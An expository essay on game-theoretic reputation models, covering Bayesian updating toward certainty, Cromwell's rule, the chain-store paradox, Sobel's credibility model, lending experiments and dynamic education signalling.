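# Can trust in a system be fixed at certainty? What reputation models of repeated signalling imply

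## Types, beliefs and three ways of being certain

In game theory, a player's reputation is what others believe about his hidden character after watching him act. Economists have built formal models of reputation since 1982. *The Economics of Trust and Reputation* (Cabral, 2005) mentions applications to governments that want the public to think them strict on inflation, monopolists that want rivals to think them ready for a fight, and sellers who want buyers to think their goods reliable. In all these models, an informed player knows his own motives. An observer does not, so she starts with some doubt and revises her opinion as she watches him act. The subject here is whether that doubt can ever vanish and, if it does, whether it can return.

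### An adviser of unknown honesty

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models relationships in which one agent must decide whether to trust another, who can demonstrate reliability only through actions. For example, an investor consults the same adviser every week. On Monday he tells her whether to buy a certain share, and by Friday she knows whether he told her the truth. An honest adviser reports what he knows whatever he stands to gain, while an opportunistic one profits from misleading her and tells the truth only while that serves him. An agent becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations he then benefits from exploiting that credibility.

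The adviser's *type* is his private characteristic, honest or opportunistic. The honest adviser is a *commitment type*, who follows one fixed rule whatever the incentives. The opportunist is a *normal type*, who acts for gain and may imitate the honest adviser. The investor's *prior* is the probability she assigns to the adviser being honest before she first consults him. Her *posterior* is the probability she assigns after seeing some advice, and it becomes her prior for the following week. Her *trust* at any date is the probability she assigns at that date. A *strategy* is a complete plan for what a given type of adviser would say, or whether the investor would follow the advice, in each week after each possible history. Game theorists call the whole arrangement a repeated signalling game with incomplete information. It is a signalling game because each piece of advice affects that week's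 profit and also carries information about the adviser.

The investor can learn from advice only if she has a view of how each type would behave, but an opportunist's behaviour depends on what he expects her to conclude. The usual solution to this circularity is *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for the observer after every history. Each player's strategy must be the best one available from every point in the game onward, given the beliefs and the other player's strategy. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the strategies give the observed event a positive probability.

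A two-week version illustrates these conditions. Suppose that a lie earns the opportunist $3,000 in the first week and $10,000 in the second, that the investor drops him if she catches him lying, and that she trusts him enough at the start to expect a profit from following his advice. The opportunist lies in the second week because he has no later earnings to lose. In the first week he tells the truth, giving up $3,000 to earn $10,000 later. Both types therefore act alike that week, or *pool*, and the investor's posterior equals her prior. If the two sums are swapped, the opportunist lies in the first week to take the $10,000, while the honest adviser still tells the truth. The types then *separate*, and by the end of that week the investor is certain which one she has hired.

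In the pooling case neither type lies in the first week, so a lie then would be an *off-path event*, one with probability zero in equilibrium. Bayes' rule does not determine what the observer should believe after such an event, and from 1987 game theorists argued over which beliefs to allow. This freedom matters even in single-round games. A 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture shows that the job-market game, in which employers infer a worker's ability from schooling, has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling equilibria and some semi-separating ones. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some type randomizes between imitating another type and revealing itself, so the observer only partly learns the type.

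### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. If trust is μ, the odds on honesty are μ/(1 − μ), so a trust of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1 and a trust of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | honest) / P(evidence | opportunistic)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Evidence that is equally likely from both types has a ratio of 1 and does not change beliefs, so the investor learns nothing from pooling.

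Suppose for now that the investor cannot tell on Friday whether the adviser lied. She sees only whether his call was right, a case of *imperfect monitoring*. An honest adviser's calls are right 80% of the time and an opportunist's 40%. Given the adviser's type, whether he is right one week is independent of the other weeks. A correct call is twice as likely from an honest adviser, so each one doubles the odds that he is honest. Starting from even odds, ten correct calls in a row give odds of 2¹⁰ = 1024 to 1, a trust of 1024/1025, or about 0.999. Twenty give odds of just over a million to one. After *n* correct calls in a row, trust is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is below 1 for every finite *n*.

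A wrong call has probability 0.2 from an honest adviser and 0.6 from an opportunist, so it divides the odds that the adviser is honest by three. One mistake after ten good weeks lowers the investor's odds from 1024 to 1 to about 341 to 1, a change she would hardly notice. Seven mistakes in a row after those ten weeks would bring her below even odds. In odds form, Cabral's general formula for a seller with any number of successes and failures is the same multiplication, with one factor for each success and one for each failure.

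The adviser's strategy affects the investor's beliefs through the likelihoods. When the investor can check every report for truth, the update depends on *q*, the probability that an opportunist tells the truth this week. An honest adviser always does, so a truthful report multiplies the odds that the adviser is honest by 1/*q*. The odds don't change if *q* is 1, where the types pool, and become infinite if *q* is 0, where they separate. At *q* = ½ a truthful report doubles the odds, as a correct call did under imperfect monitoring, and ten of them again lead to 1024 to 1. Unlike a wrong call under imperfect monitoring, however, a false report has a likelihood ratio of zero, because an honest adviser never lies, so it reduces the odds to zero even after ten truthful weeks.

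### How an observer arrives at certainty

Bayes' rule can change trust that lies between 0 and 1, but it cannot move trust that is exactly 0 or exactly 1. These two probabilities are therefore called *absorbing*. The rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the likelihood of the evidence, and zero times any likelihood is zero. An investor who gives honesty no chance will still give it none after a thousand truthful reports. An investor whose trust is 1 gives opportunism no chance, so her trust doesn't change either. Under imperfect monitoring, even an honest adviser could make a hundred wrong calls in succession, with a probability of roughly one in 10⁷⁰, so she attributes the run to bad luck and her trust stays at 1.

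This holds only for evidence to which the observer gives positive probability. Suppose the investor is certain that her adviser is honest and that honest advisers never lie. If she then catches him lying, she has seen something to which she gave zero probability. Applying the formula would mean dividing zero by zero, so she needs some other rule for revising her beliefs.

The investor might have become certain in any of three ways, each with a different basis for the certainty. In the simplest, she assumes it by starting with a prior of 0 or 1, perhaps because she never considered the alternative. No evidence that she thinks possible can change this belief, even though it wasn't based on evidence.

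An observer who starts in doubt can also become certain through revelation, where a single act settles the matter because the other type would never do it. In one of Cabral's examples, a seller imitates a type whose products always work, and his first failure exposes him as an imitator. In another, the other type always produces duds, so a seller's first success shows that he is not that type.

A false report reveals an opportunist with certainty only if honest advisers never give one. Suppose opportunists tell the truth half the time, and the investor catches a false report when her odds are 1024 to 1 in favour of honesty. If honest advisers never slip, her trust falls to 0, which settles the question. If she allows that an honest adviser gives a false report once in a thousand consultations, the ten good weeks give odds of about 1014 to 1, and the false report multiplies them by 0.001/0.5,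 or 0.002. That leaves her at about 2 to 1 in favour of honesty, a trust of 0.67, and she might reasonably keep the adviser.

The remaining way is to approach certainty in the limit. In Cabral's model of noisy sales, each type of seller succeeds with a fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1. By the law of large numbers, the buyers' belief that the seller is good converges to 1 if he is good and to 0 if he is bad, but it doesn't reach either value at any date. However close to certain the buyers are, they can still lower their trust after the next failure, though after a longer good record it takes a longer bad one to change their minds. All this assumes that the seller's type never changes, which some models from 2001 onward do not assume.

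### Knowing the type and predicting the act

An investor can be certain of her adviser's type without being certain what he will do next. Cabral distinguishes believing that an agent *is* something from expecting him to *do* something. He calls the belief about type "reputation" and the expectation about conduct "trust", whereas here "trust" means the belief about type. Under imperfect monitoring, an investor with trust μ expects next week's call to be right with probability 0.8μ + 0.4(1 − μ). Even if she is certain of her adviser's type (μ = 1), she still expects one call in five to be wrong.

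Conversely, in the two-week game where the larger prize comes second, an investor may put even odds on her adviser's type yet be certain that he will tell the truth in the first week, because both types do. She therefore learns nothing about his type when he does.

Cabral's simplest model separates belief about a seller's type from expectations about his behaviour. A seller can supply a good product at cost *e* or a worthless one at no cost. Buyers cannot inspect the product beforehand, and they pay 1 if they expect it to work. After one failure they never buy again. If the seller keeps up quality, he earns 1 − *e* every period, worth (1 − *e*)/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the value to him today of one unit of income next period. If he cheats, he earns 1 once and then nothing. He therefore does better by keeping up quality whenever δ exceeds *e*. Everyone in this game knows that the seller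 is self-interested, so trust in the sense of a belief about type is zero, yet the buyers correctly expect the next product to work. This outcome depends on mutual expectations, because the same game has another equilibrium in which he always cheats and nobody pays. A long run of good products from such a seller is evidence of his incentives, but little evidence of how he would behave without them.

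### Whether anyone should be certain

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a reasonable person may ever assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonably rigid to hold a belief that no evidence could alter. He proposed an additional requirement for Bayesians, that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. On a continuum, single points already have probability zero, so there he asked that the probability density be positive everywhere. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who urged the Church of Scotland in a 1650 letter to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (quoted in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*). The rule does not apply to logic, so Lindley had no objection to certainty about the millionth digit of π, which a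 long and accurate calculation can settle.

Lindley's main example is a scientist who is sure that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros, she still puts the chance of a one in the next place at one half. She breaks no law of probability, and she even expects to be well calibrated, because she thinks a string of a hundred zeros will almost never occur. A second scientist can avoid her mistake by treating the coin's bias as unknown and learning it from the data, but if the sequence then alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, he too will say one half every time. A model in which each toss depends on the one before can handle alternation but fails on a more elaborate pattern. Each model leaves out possibilities that the next one allows. Lindley advised scientists to keep using simple models, but to give them a probability close to one rather than exactly one,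 and to be prepared to abandon them. He also had a social reason for this advice, which was that no experiment can bring two scientists to agree if one rules out what the other thinks possible.

Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* reaches a similar conclusion using log odds. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so going from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes about as much evidence as going from 0.5 to 0.91. Certainty corresponds to infinite log odds, so someone who starts with finite log odds cannot reach it through a finite number of observations of finite strength.

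This argument is decisive against the claim that certainty in the limit is reached at any date. It is weaker than it looks against revelation, because an act that one type never takes has a likelihood ratio of zero or infinity and is therefore infinitely strong evidence. To rule out revelation too, an observer must apply Cromwell's rule to conduct as well as to types, and give some probability to an honest adviser making a false report. Such an observer can only approach certainty. Reputation models very often do not apply the rule to conduct, and commitment types who never deviate are a large part of what makes these models tractable.

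The case for certainty comes from the philosophy of belief. In *Belief and certainty*, Dodd (2016) argues that to believe something is to have a credence, or degree of belief, of 1 in it. In one of his arguments, a detective says that the murderer was either Smith or Jones, and that it probably wasn't Smith. It would be very odd for him to deny that it was probably Jones. But if his credence in "Smith or Jones" is only 0.9, split equally between the two men, then his credence in "not Smith" is 0.55, which counts as probable, while his credence in "Jones" is 0.45, which does not. The inference is safe only if his credence in "Smith or Jones" is 1. Dodd also points out that a belief, like a map, represents the world as being one way and is wrong if the world is otherwise, whereas someone who puts the probability at 0.999 has allowed for that possibility.

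The obvious objection is that a person with credence 1 in a proposition ought to stake anything on it for no reward, and hardly anyone would do that for an ordinary belief. Dodd replies that being offered the bet may change the credence, since it brings to mind possibilities that the person had not been considering. Clarke (2013), in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, holds the related view that degrees of belief vary with context and outright belief is belief to degree 1.

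A harder objection is that beliefs with credence 1 could never rationally yield to evidence, because Bayes' rule does not change them. Dodd replies that Bayesian updating is not always the right response to experience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Weisberg, in which someone sees a jellybean that looks blue and then notices that the lamp above it has a blue tint. The second experience should undo the confidence that the first one gave, and the order of the two should make no difference. Weisberg argued that the standard rules of updating cannot make the order irrelevant while also letting the force of an experience depend on background beliefs.

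This answer is respectable, but it does little to support the idea of permanent trust. Dodd defends a kind of certainty that a person can lose when offered a bet or reminded of an unlikely possibility, and his case for its being rational depends on this fragility. The investor in the standard reputation model cannot lose her certainty this way. She revises her beliefs only by Bayes' rule, so a friend who asks whether she would stake her house on the adviser's honesty gives her no reason, within the model, to reconsider.

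## From 1982: how a small doubt creates a reputation

The first formal reputation models answered a puzzle about observers who start out certain and never change their minds. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local trader decides whether to open a competing shop. If he does, the chain can share the market with him or start a price war that costs them both money. Most people would expect the chain to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest.

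Reasoning backward from the last town gives a different answer. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later traders to deter, so it shares the market, and the trader enters because he knows this. The trader in the nineteenth town knows that nothing the chain does to him will affect the twentieth, so he expects it to share as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every trader enters and the chain never fights. Selten thought that explaining what people would really do required a theory of limited rationality.

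Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the result to the traders' certainty. They all know what the chain gains and loses, they all know that the others know it, and so on without end, a condition called *common knowledge*. Each trader is therefore certain by assumption, like the investor who starts with a prior of 0 or 1. Even if the chain had fought nineteen entrants in a row, the twentieth would still expect it to share, because no observation can reduce what Milgrom and Roberts call his "absolute confidence" in his forecast.

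Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts, in the same journal issue, kept the players fully rational but removed this certainty. They found that a very small doubt about the chain was enough to make it fight.

### The incumbent that might prefer to fight

Kreps and Wilson have one established firm, the incumbent, meet a series of possible entrants. The incumbent is either *weak*, which makes it a normal type that loses by fighting, or *strong*, which means that it actually prefers a fight. Each round has these payoffs, where *a* is greater than 1 and *b* lies between 0 and 1:

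| What happens | Entrant | Weak incumbent | Strong incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Entrant enters, incumbent gives way | *b* | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | *b* − 1 | −1 | 0 |

The incumbent knows its type. The entrants do not, but they see everything that happened in earlier rounds. Their belief that the incumbent is strong has the same role as the investor's trust, except that a high belief means they fear the incumbent.

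Milgrom and Roberts introduced the doubt differently from Kreps and Wilson. In their model, an incumbent that maximizes profit always loses by fighting, but entrants think there is a small chance that the incumbent they face follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every entrant or giving way to every entrant. They also gave incumbents a range of possible costs of fighting, so that no firm has to randomize in equilibrium. The results are similar, but Kreps and Wilson's version is easier to work through by hand.

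### Deriving the thresholds

Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the present one, and let *p* be the probability the current entrant assigns to the incumbent being strong. If the entrant expects a fight with overall probability *f*, his average payoff from entering is *b*(1 − *f*) + (*b* − 1)*f* = *b* − *f*. He therefore enters if *f* < *b* and stays out if *f* > *b*.

In the last round a weak incumbent gives way, because it has no later entrant to deter. Only a strong incumbent fights, so *f* equals *p*, and the last entrant stays out if *p* is above *b*.

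With two rounds left, a weak incumbent has a reason to fight, because fighting can keep the last entrant out. If *p* is already above *b*, it can fight with certainty, as a strong incumbent would. The last entrant then learns nothing from the fight, so *p* stays above *b* and the entrant stays out. The incumbent gives up 1 by fighting and gains *a*, which is more than 1.

If *p* is below *b*, a weak incumbent must randomize in equilibrium, fighting just often enough that a fight raises the belief exactly to *b*. If entrants expected a weak incumbent always to give way, a fight would prove strength and keep the last entrant out, so a weak incumbent would want to fight. If they expected it always to fight, a fight would leave the belief below *b* and the last entrant would come in anyway, so the incumbent would lose 1 and gain nothing.

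Bayes' rule gives *f*, the overall frequency of fighting. A strong incumbent always fights, so the belief that the incumbent is strong is *p*/*f* after a fight. Setting this equal to *b* gives *f* = *p*/*b*. The entrant with two rounds left enters if *f* is below *b*, which means *p* is below *b*².

The argument repeats for every earlier round. With *n* rounds left, the weak incumbent fights for certain if *p* is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Otherwise it mixes so that a fight brings the belief up to *b*ⁿ⁻¹, the threshold of the next entrant:

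overall probability of a fight = *p* / *b*ⁿ⁻¹

entrant stays out if *p* > *b*ⁿ, and enters if *p* < *b*ⁿ

A weak incumbent is willing to randomize because the expected gain from a fight equals its cost of 1. After a fight, the belief is exactly at the next entrant's threshold, so he is indifferent, and in equilibrium he stays out with probability 1/*a*. This gives the incumbent an expected gain of *a* × 1/*a* = 1. It expects no further net gain, because if that entrant stays out, the belief doesn't change while the threshold rises, so the one after him enters.

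Kreps and Wilson show that, apart from borderline priors, play must follow this pattern as long as fighting never makes entrants think the incumbent is weaker. Without that condition, there are stranger equilibria. For example, with two rounds, *b* = 0.5 and a prior of 2/3, both types of incumbent may give way to the first entrant because a fight would lower the second entrant's belief that the incumbent is strong to 1/4. Bayes' rule doesn't rule this out, because neither type fights the first entrant in that equilibrium and the rule doesn't determine beliefs after an event with zero probability.

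### Ten rounds, and a prior of one in a thousand

If *b* = 0.5, the threshold with ten rounds left is 0.5¹⁰, or 1/1024, slightly less than 0.001. An entrant who thinks the incumbent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being strong therefore stays out if at least ten rounds remain. In a game of a hundred rounds, the first 91 entrants stay out even though they all think the incumbent is almost certainly weak.

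The entrant with nine rounds left is more willing to challenge, because his threshold is 1/512. Suppose entrants challenge each of a thousand incumbents, one strong and 999 weak, in every round from the ninth-last onward. The table shows how many of the weak ones keep fighting.

| Rounds left | Entrant's threshold | Belief before | Weak incumbents that fight | Belief after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
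| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/1000 | no entry | no fight |
| 9 | 1/512 | 1/1000 | 255 of 999 | 1/256 |
| 8 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 127 of 255 | 1/128 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1/128 | 63 of 127 | 1/64 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 31 of 63 | 1/32 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 15 of 31 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 7 of 15 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 of 7 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 of 3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 of 1 | 1 |

The first fight multiplies the belief by about four, raising it from 0.001 to the next entrant's threshold of 1/256. After that, each fight that directly follows another doubles the belief. If an entrant on this path stays out, the belief doesn't change, and the next fight has to multiply it by four to reach the next entrant's threshold.

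The belief rises because weak incumbents drop out. After the first fight the strong firm has 255 weak imitators, and after the second it has 127. In each round the weak type reveals itself with some probability and otherwise copies the strong type, a process called *attrition*. A weak incumbent challenged in every round from the ninth-last onward has about one chance in a thousand of reaching the last round with its reputation intact.

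The belief that the incumbent is strong can reach zero more easily than one. A strong incumbent never gives way, so a single surrender takes the belief to zero. Kreps and Wilson assume that it stays there even if the incumbent later fights, an assumption that theorists began to dispute in 1987. A fight before the last round cannot take the belief to one, because some weak incumbents would also have fought. A fight in the last round does prove that the incumbent is strong, but no entrants remain to act on it.

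### Reputation without evidence

Entrants who stay out learn nothing about whether the incumbent is strong or weak, however long the peace lasts. Their belief that it is strong remains at exactly 0.001 through the first 91 rounds of the hundred-round game. In the first 90 rounds, they would have learned nothing even by challenging it, because a weak incumbent would have fought as surely as a strong one. They are certain that the incumbent would fight and almost certain that fighting would be against its immediate interest.

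Milgrom and Roberts found an extreme version of this in their model. As the entrants' doubts shrink toward zero, so does the chance that anyone ever sees a fight, but the chance that fighting deters entry does not. Very small doubts can thus support a reputation that hardly ever has to be demonstrated.

A prior of exactly zero leads to a completely different result. With any positive prior, the weak incumbent's average payoff per round approaches *a* as the game gets longer, whereas with a prior of zero Selten's argument applies and the average is 0 at any length. This jump is a practical reason to take Lindley's advice against zero priors seriously, since a modeller who rounds one in a thousand down to nothing predicts entry in every town, and one who keeps it predicts almost none. (Theorists later derived general payoff bounds for patient players, from 1989 onward.)

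Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that a reputation can survive even if every entrant knows for certain that the incumbent is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The incumbent's incentives also depend on what it thinks the other entrants believe, so it may fight one entrant to preserve its reputation among the rest. An entrant who expects this stays out.

How long the imitation lasts depends on the incumbent's patience. If it values a unit of income next round at less than 1/(*a* + 1) of a unit now, a weak incumbent gives way at the first entry. This reveals its type immediately, as happened with the opportunistic adviser when the larger prize came first.

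Kreps and Wilson also studied a single entrant who can enter repeatedly and may himself be strong, meaning that he gains by entering even if the incumbent fights. An entrant who stays out reveals that he is weak, just as an incumbent does by giving way, and both take losses until one of them backs down. In equilibrium a weak player eventually gives in with probability one. Both players become certain that the other is strong only if both are strong, and only after they have fought to the end.

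### Friends, enemies and the size of the prize

In the chain-store game, a player benefits from a bad reputation. Sobel's model of credibility concerns a good reputation, which an untrustworthy person can build by being helpful. The informed player is either a friend, who shares the interests of the person he advises, or an enemy, who opposes them. An enemy has a reason to help for a while because he can mislead her only if she believes him. Sobel uses this to explain why people can sustain long relationships without a binding contract. The future value of being believed takes the place of the contract, and the enemy betrays her when that value no longer outweighs what he would gain by doing so now.

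When the adviser lies depends on the stakes. Suppose a successful lie would earn him $1,000 in most weeks but $50,000 in one week out of twenty, at random. As in the two-week game, the investor drops him after his first lie. Suppose also that he discounts income by 1% a week and has no retirement date. The prospect of lying in the next large week is worth about $41,600 to him today, far more than $1,000, so he tells the truth in every small week. He lies in the first large week, because $50,000 now is worth more to him than waiting for another chance at the same sum.

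Thirty truthful reports in small weeks therefore don't change the investor's trust, but one in a large week would settle the question, because an enemy would have lied then. A good record is evidence only to the extent that the bad type would have produced a worse one.

Changing one assumption gives the small weeks some value. Suppose one enemy in ten is so short of money that he lies at the first opportunity, however small. The first truthful report then multiplies the odds on friendship by 1/0.9, which raises an even-odds investor's trust from 0.5 to about 0.53. The next twenty-nine small weeks add nothing, because the first report has already ruled out the impatient enemies and the patient ones all tell the truth in those weeks. Starting with small sums limits the loss from an early betrayal, but it tests only for people who would betray someone over a small sum.

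The enemy's plan works only if the investor still follows his advice when the large week comes. If she understands his incentives, she knows that his good advice in the small weeks has given her almost no new reason to follow him. She should then follow him in the large week only if her initial trust already justified the larger risk. An investor who simply counts correct reports will trust him too much and follow him anyway, as he intends.

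It also matters how easily the public can check an adviser's honesty. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers, such as company insiders and market gurus, whose private information is unreliable. Because the public can monitor these advisers only imperfectly, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", and no longer has to save his credibility for a single betrayal. Benabou and Laroque concluded that markets may need restrictions on insider trading where the public cannot easily verify honesty.

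### Lending money in the laboratory

In equilibria of this kind, people must randomize at exact rates and expect others to do the same. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested whether people actually do this. In their experiment, a borrower meets eight bankers in turn. Each banker sees what happened before and decides whether to lend. A borrower who gets a loan then decides whether to repay it or default.

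The experimenters paid most borrowers in a way that made default more attractive, and a few in a way that made repayment more attractive. They told the bankers how likely they were to meet one of the few, 10% in some sessions and 33% in others. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the 33% sessions, in an experimental currency that players later exchanged for dollars:

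| What happens | Banker | Ordinary borrower |
|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 |
| Loan repaid | 40 | 60 |
| Default | −100 | 150 |

A banker gains by lending if the probability of repayment exceeds 11/14, or about 0.79. This number takes the place of *b* in the chain-store game, and the thresholds are again powers of it. With a prior of one third, these thresholds imply that an ordinary borrower should always repay in the first three rounds, default about one time in five in the fourth, and default increasingly often after that.

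In the chain-store game, a strong reputation prevents learning, because an entrant who fears the incumbent stays out and learns nothing. In lending, however, a weak reputation has this effect. A banker who distrusts the borrower refuses the loan and learns nothing, so a borrower whom the bankers have stopped trusting gets no chance to show that they are wrong.

After many repetitions, play roughly matched the equilibrium. Defaults became more frequent in later rounds, as the theory predicts, but Camerer and Weigelt found that borrowers repaid for longer and more often than predicted. The bankers' lending often matched the predictions too, although some occasionally lent to a borrower who had already defaulted.

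Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by a *homemade prior*. They suggested that, beyond the announced probability, bankers believed 17% of ordinary borrowers would repay as if they preferred to. In the 33% sessions, this raises the starting belief to about 0.44. Under the thresholds, the first defaults should then come in the fifth round instead of the fourth, because bankers who start with more trust go longer before they need further evidence.

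The figure was close to 17% in both designs. The experimenters then ran sessions in which no borrower had been given a preference for repaying and the bankers did not know that such borrowers had ever existed. The best estimate was again about 17%. The players acted as if a borrower might be honest, even though the experimenters had set that probability to zero.

The evidence for a constant 17% is thinner than this agreement suggests. Schmidt points out that the estimates used only the first round in which defaults became common. He fitted several models to the play in every round, allowing for some proportion of random moves. For the sessions without honest borrowers, the ordinary equilibrium did no better than treating every move as random, which is unsurprising because it predicts that nobody lends. Adding a homemade prior reduced the estimated share of random moves to 48% in the first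 third of play and 19% in the last. The theory clearly needs some such belief, and players were also learning as they went. But Schmidt found that the size of the adjustments the theory needed was not consistent across designs.

Lending after a default is harder to reconcile with the standard equilibrium, in which one default reduces trust to zero. In Schmidt's own model, players expect any move to go wrong occasionally, as when a cheque gets lost in the post. A default lowers a banker's trust from 0.9 to about 0.47 if he expects one move in ten to be replaced by a coin toss and thinks an ordinary borrower intends to repay half the time. A borrower with a good history can still get loans after a missed payment that would stop bankers lending to one with a poor history.

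Allowing for errors also weakens the imitation. If an ordinary borrower always intended to repay, a missed payment would look like an accident whoever missed it and would not change the banker's belief. The borrower could then default without losing anything. Schmidt proves that when errors are possible, certain repayment in the second-to-last round cannot be part of an equilibrium, except at a single borderline belief. So in the standard model, an opportunist behaves perfectly in the early rounds partly because observers treat one bad act as conclusive.

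Changing the payoffs tests the theory more severely than changing the prior. Schmidt describes a follow-up experiment in which Neral and Ochs reduced what ordinary borrowers gained by defaulting. In equilibrium, bankers should then lend less, although common sense suggests they should lend more. Once the randomizing begins, a banker's rate of lending only has to keep the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting, and a smaller temptation needs a smaller reward to balance it. With the payoffs in the table, the rate is 9/14, or 64%. If default paid 100 instead of 150, it would be 4/9, or 44%. Borrowers should not change their behaviour. Neither prediction held, and no homemade prior can make the theory fit these results.

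Schmidt reports similarly mixed results from an experiment by Jung, Kagel and Levin on the chain-store game itself. Incumbents built reputations even when the experimenters had made none of them strong, so Selten's complete unravelling did not occur. But play persistently departed from the equilibrium in ways that homemade priors did not explain.

Something like a reputation may also form through learning. Strategic teaching models assume that short-term players, such as the bankers, learn from experience what usually happens, and that some long-term players notice this and behave well to teach them to expect good behaviour. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) tested this idea on 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round trust and entry games, and found that it fitted modestly better than an equilibrium model that allows for errors.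 A banker who learns this way only has to remember how often loans were repaid at each stage of earlier games, and doesn't need an exact belief about hidden types.

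## From 1987: whether a convinced observer may change her mind

Kreps and Wilson assumed that once an incumbent had given way, entrants would always think it weak, even if it fought every later challenger. Such assumptions became controversial when theorists began studying signals that take a long time to send. An observer may be convinced well before such a signal is complete, and what happens next depends on whether anything can still change her mind.

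### Hired on the first day of college

In Michael Spence's 1973 job-market model, employers cannot see a worker's ability but can see his education. Nöldeke and van Damme (1990), in *Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market*, use a very simple version in which education does not make anyone more productive and studying costs an able worker half as much as a less able one. The table converts their numbers to dollars and a four-year degree, with wages and costs as lifetime totals.

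| | Less able worker | Able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an employer | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a year's study | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Wage less cost, no college | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Wage less cost, four-year degree | $100,000 | $150,000 |

Firms compete for workers, so they pay each one what they expect him to be worth. If only able workers take the degree, a graduate earns $200,000 and anyone else earns $100,000. After the cost of the degree, an able worker is $50,000 better off. A less able worker would spend all his extra pay on the degree, so he may as well start work at once. If the course were any shorter, he would enrol.

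This reasoning assumes that firms have to wait until a student graduates. Suppose instead that they can hire him at any time. Since only able workers enrol, employers know on the first day of term that a student is able, and they will learn nothing more from the next four years. A firm would gain by offering him almost $200,000 that day, and competition would push the offer up to $200,000. But a less able worker could then enrol too, pay about $68 for a day's study, and leave with nearly $100,000 more than he would otherwise have earned. If everyone does this, enrolling no longer shows that a worker is able, and employers were wrong to be convinced by it.

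Nöldeke and van Damme credit Weiss (1983) with noticing the problem. Admati and Perry (1987) concluded from it that the types cannot separate when education takes time, because firms will hire an able student before he has studied long enough to deter imitators. Economists later looked for features of education that would avoid this conclusion. Weiss had already assumed that firms also care whether a worker passes his final exam, and Dilmé and Li (2012), in *Dynamic Education Signaling with Dropout*, added a risk that students drop out before they graduate.

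Nöldeke and van Damme found a solution in the competition between firms. A first-year student will turn down an offer of $190,000 if he expects rival firms to respond at once with $200,000. No firm can profit from an offer that he would accept, so each may as well wait. In the resulting equilibrium, employers are certain from the first day that the student is able, yet nobody makes him a serious offer for four years. Less able workers do not enroll because they too would have to study for all four years.

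That equilibrium requires rivals to respond instantly. If firms can make offers only at intervals, say once a month, a student who refuses one must study for another month before he hears the next. Nöldeke and van Damme prove that the types then never separate completely, provided that firms' beliefs after surprises pass a plausibility test. They also prove that separation becomes complete in the limit as the intervals shrink, as long as students have enough time to study. So Admati and Perry's conclusion holds for any fixed interval, but it matters little when firms can make offers often.

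A signal can also be too short to convince anyone completely. Suppose that no degree may last more than three years, that workers must choose their course in advance, and that half of them are able. Under Nöldeke and van Damme's formula, all the able workers and one third of the less able take the three-year degree. Employers then believe that a graduate is able with probability 0.75 and pay him $175,000. A less able graduate has spent $75,000, so he nets $100,000, the same as if he had never enrolled. Employers can be certain that a worker without a degree is less able, but they can never be certain that a graduate is able.

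### The rule and the reasons for it

Suppose instead that firms cannot approach students, but a student can leave college on any day and firms then bid for him. In an equilibrium where only able workers enrol and all of them finish, nobody leaves after a week, so Bayes' rule does not determine what employers should believe about a student who does. If they still think he is able, they will pay him $200,000, and less able workers will enrol for a week to get the same wage. If they decide he is less able, they will pay him $100,000, and less able workers will gain nothing by enrolling for a week. The types can therefore separate completely only if employers who were certain that a student was able when he enrolled would change their minds if he left after a week.

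Many modellers rule out such changes of mind. The *support* of a belief is the set of types to which it gives positive probability. Let S(*h*) be the support of the observer's belief after history *h*. A *support restriction* requires that, for every later history *h*′ that continues *h*,

S(*h*′) ⊆ S(*h*)

A type with probability zero after *h* stays at zero for the rest of the game. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, called this "never dissuaded once convinced", or NDOC. Starkov (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, applies it to events the observer expected and to events she thought impossible.

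For an investor and her adviser, the restriction makes a difference in only one of four cases:

| Trust before the event | Event | Trust after it, by Bayes' rule | Trust after it, by the support restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | One that at least one type might cause | Determined | Nothing added |
| 0.9 | One that neither type should cause | Undetermined | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | One that an honest adviser might cause | 1 | Nothing added |
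| 1 | One that an honest adviser should never cause | Undetermined | 1 |

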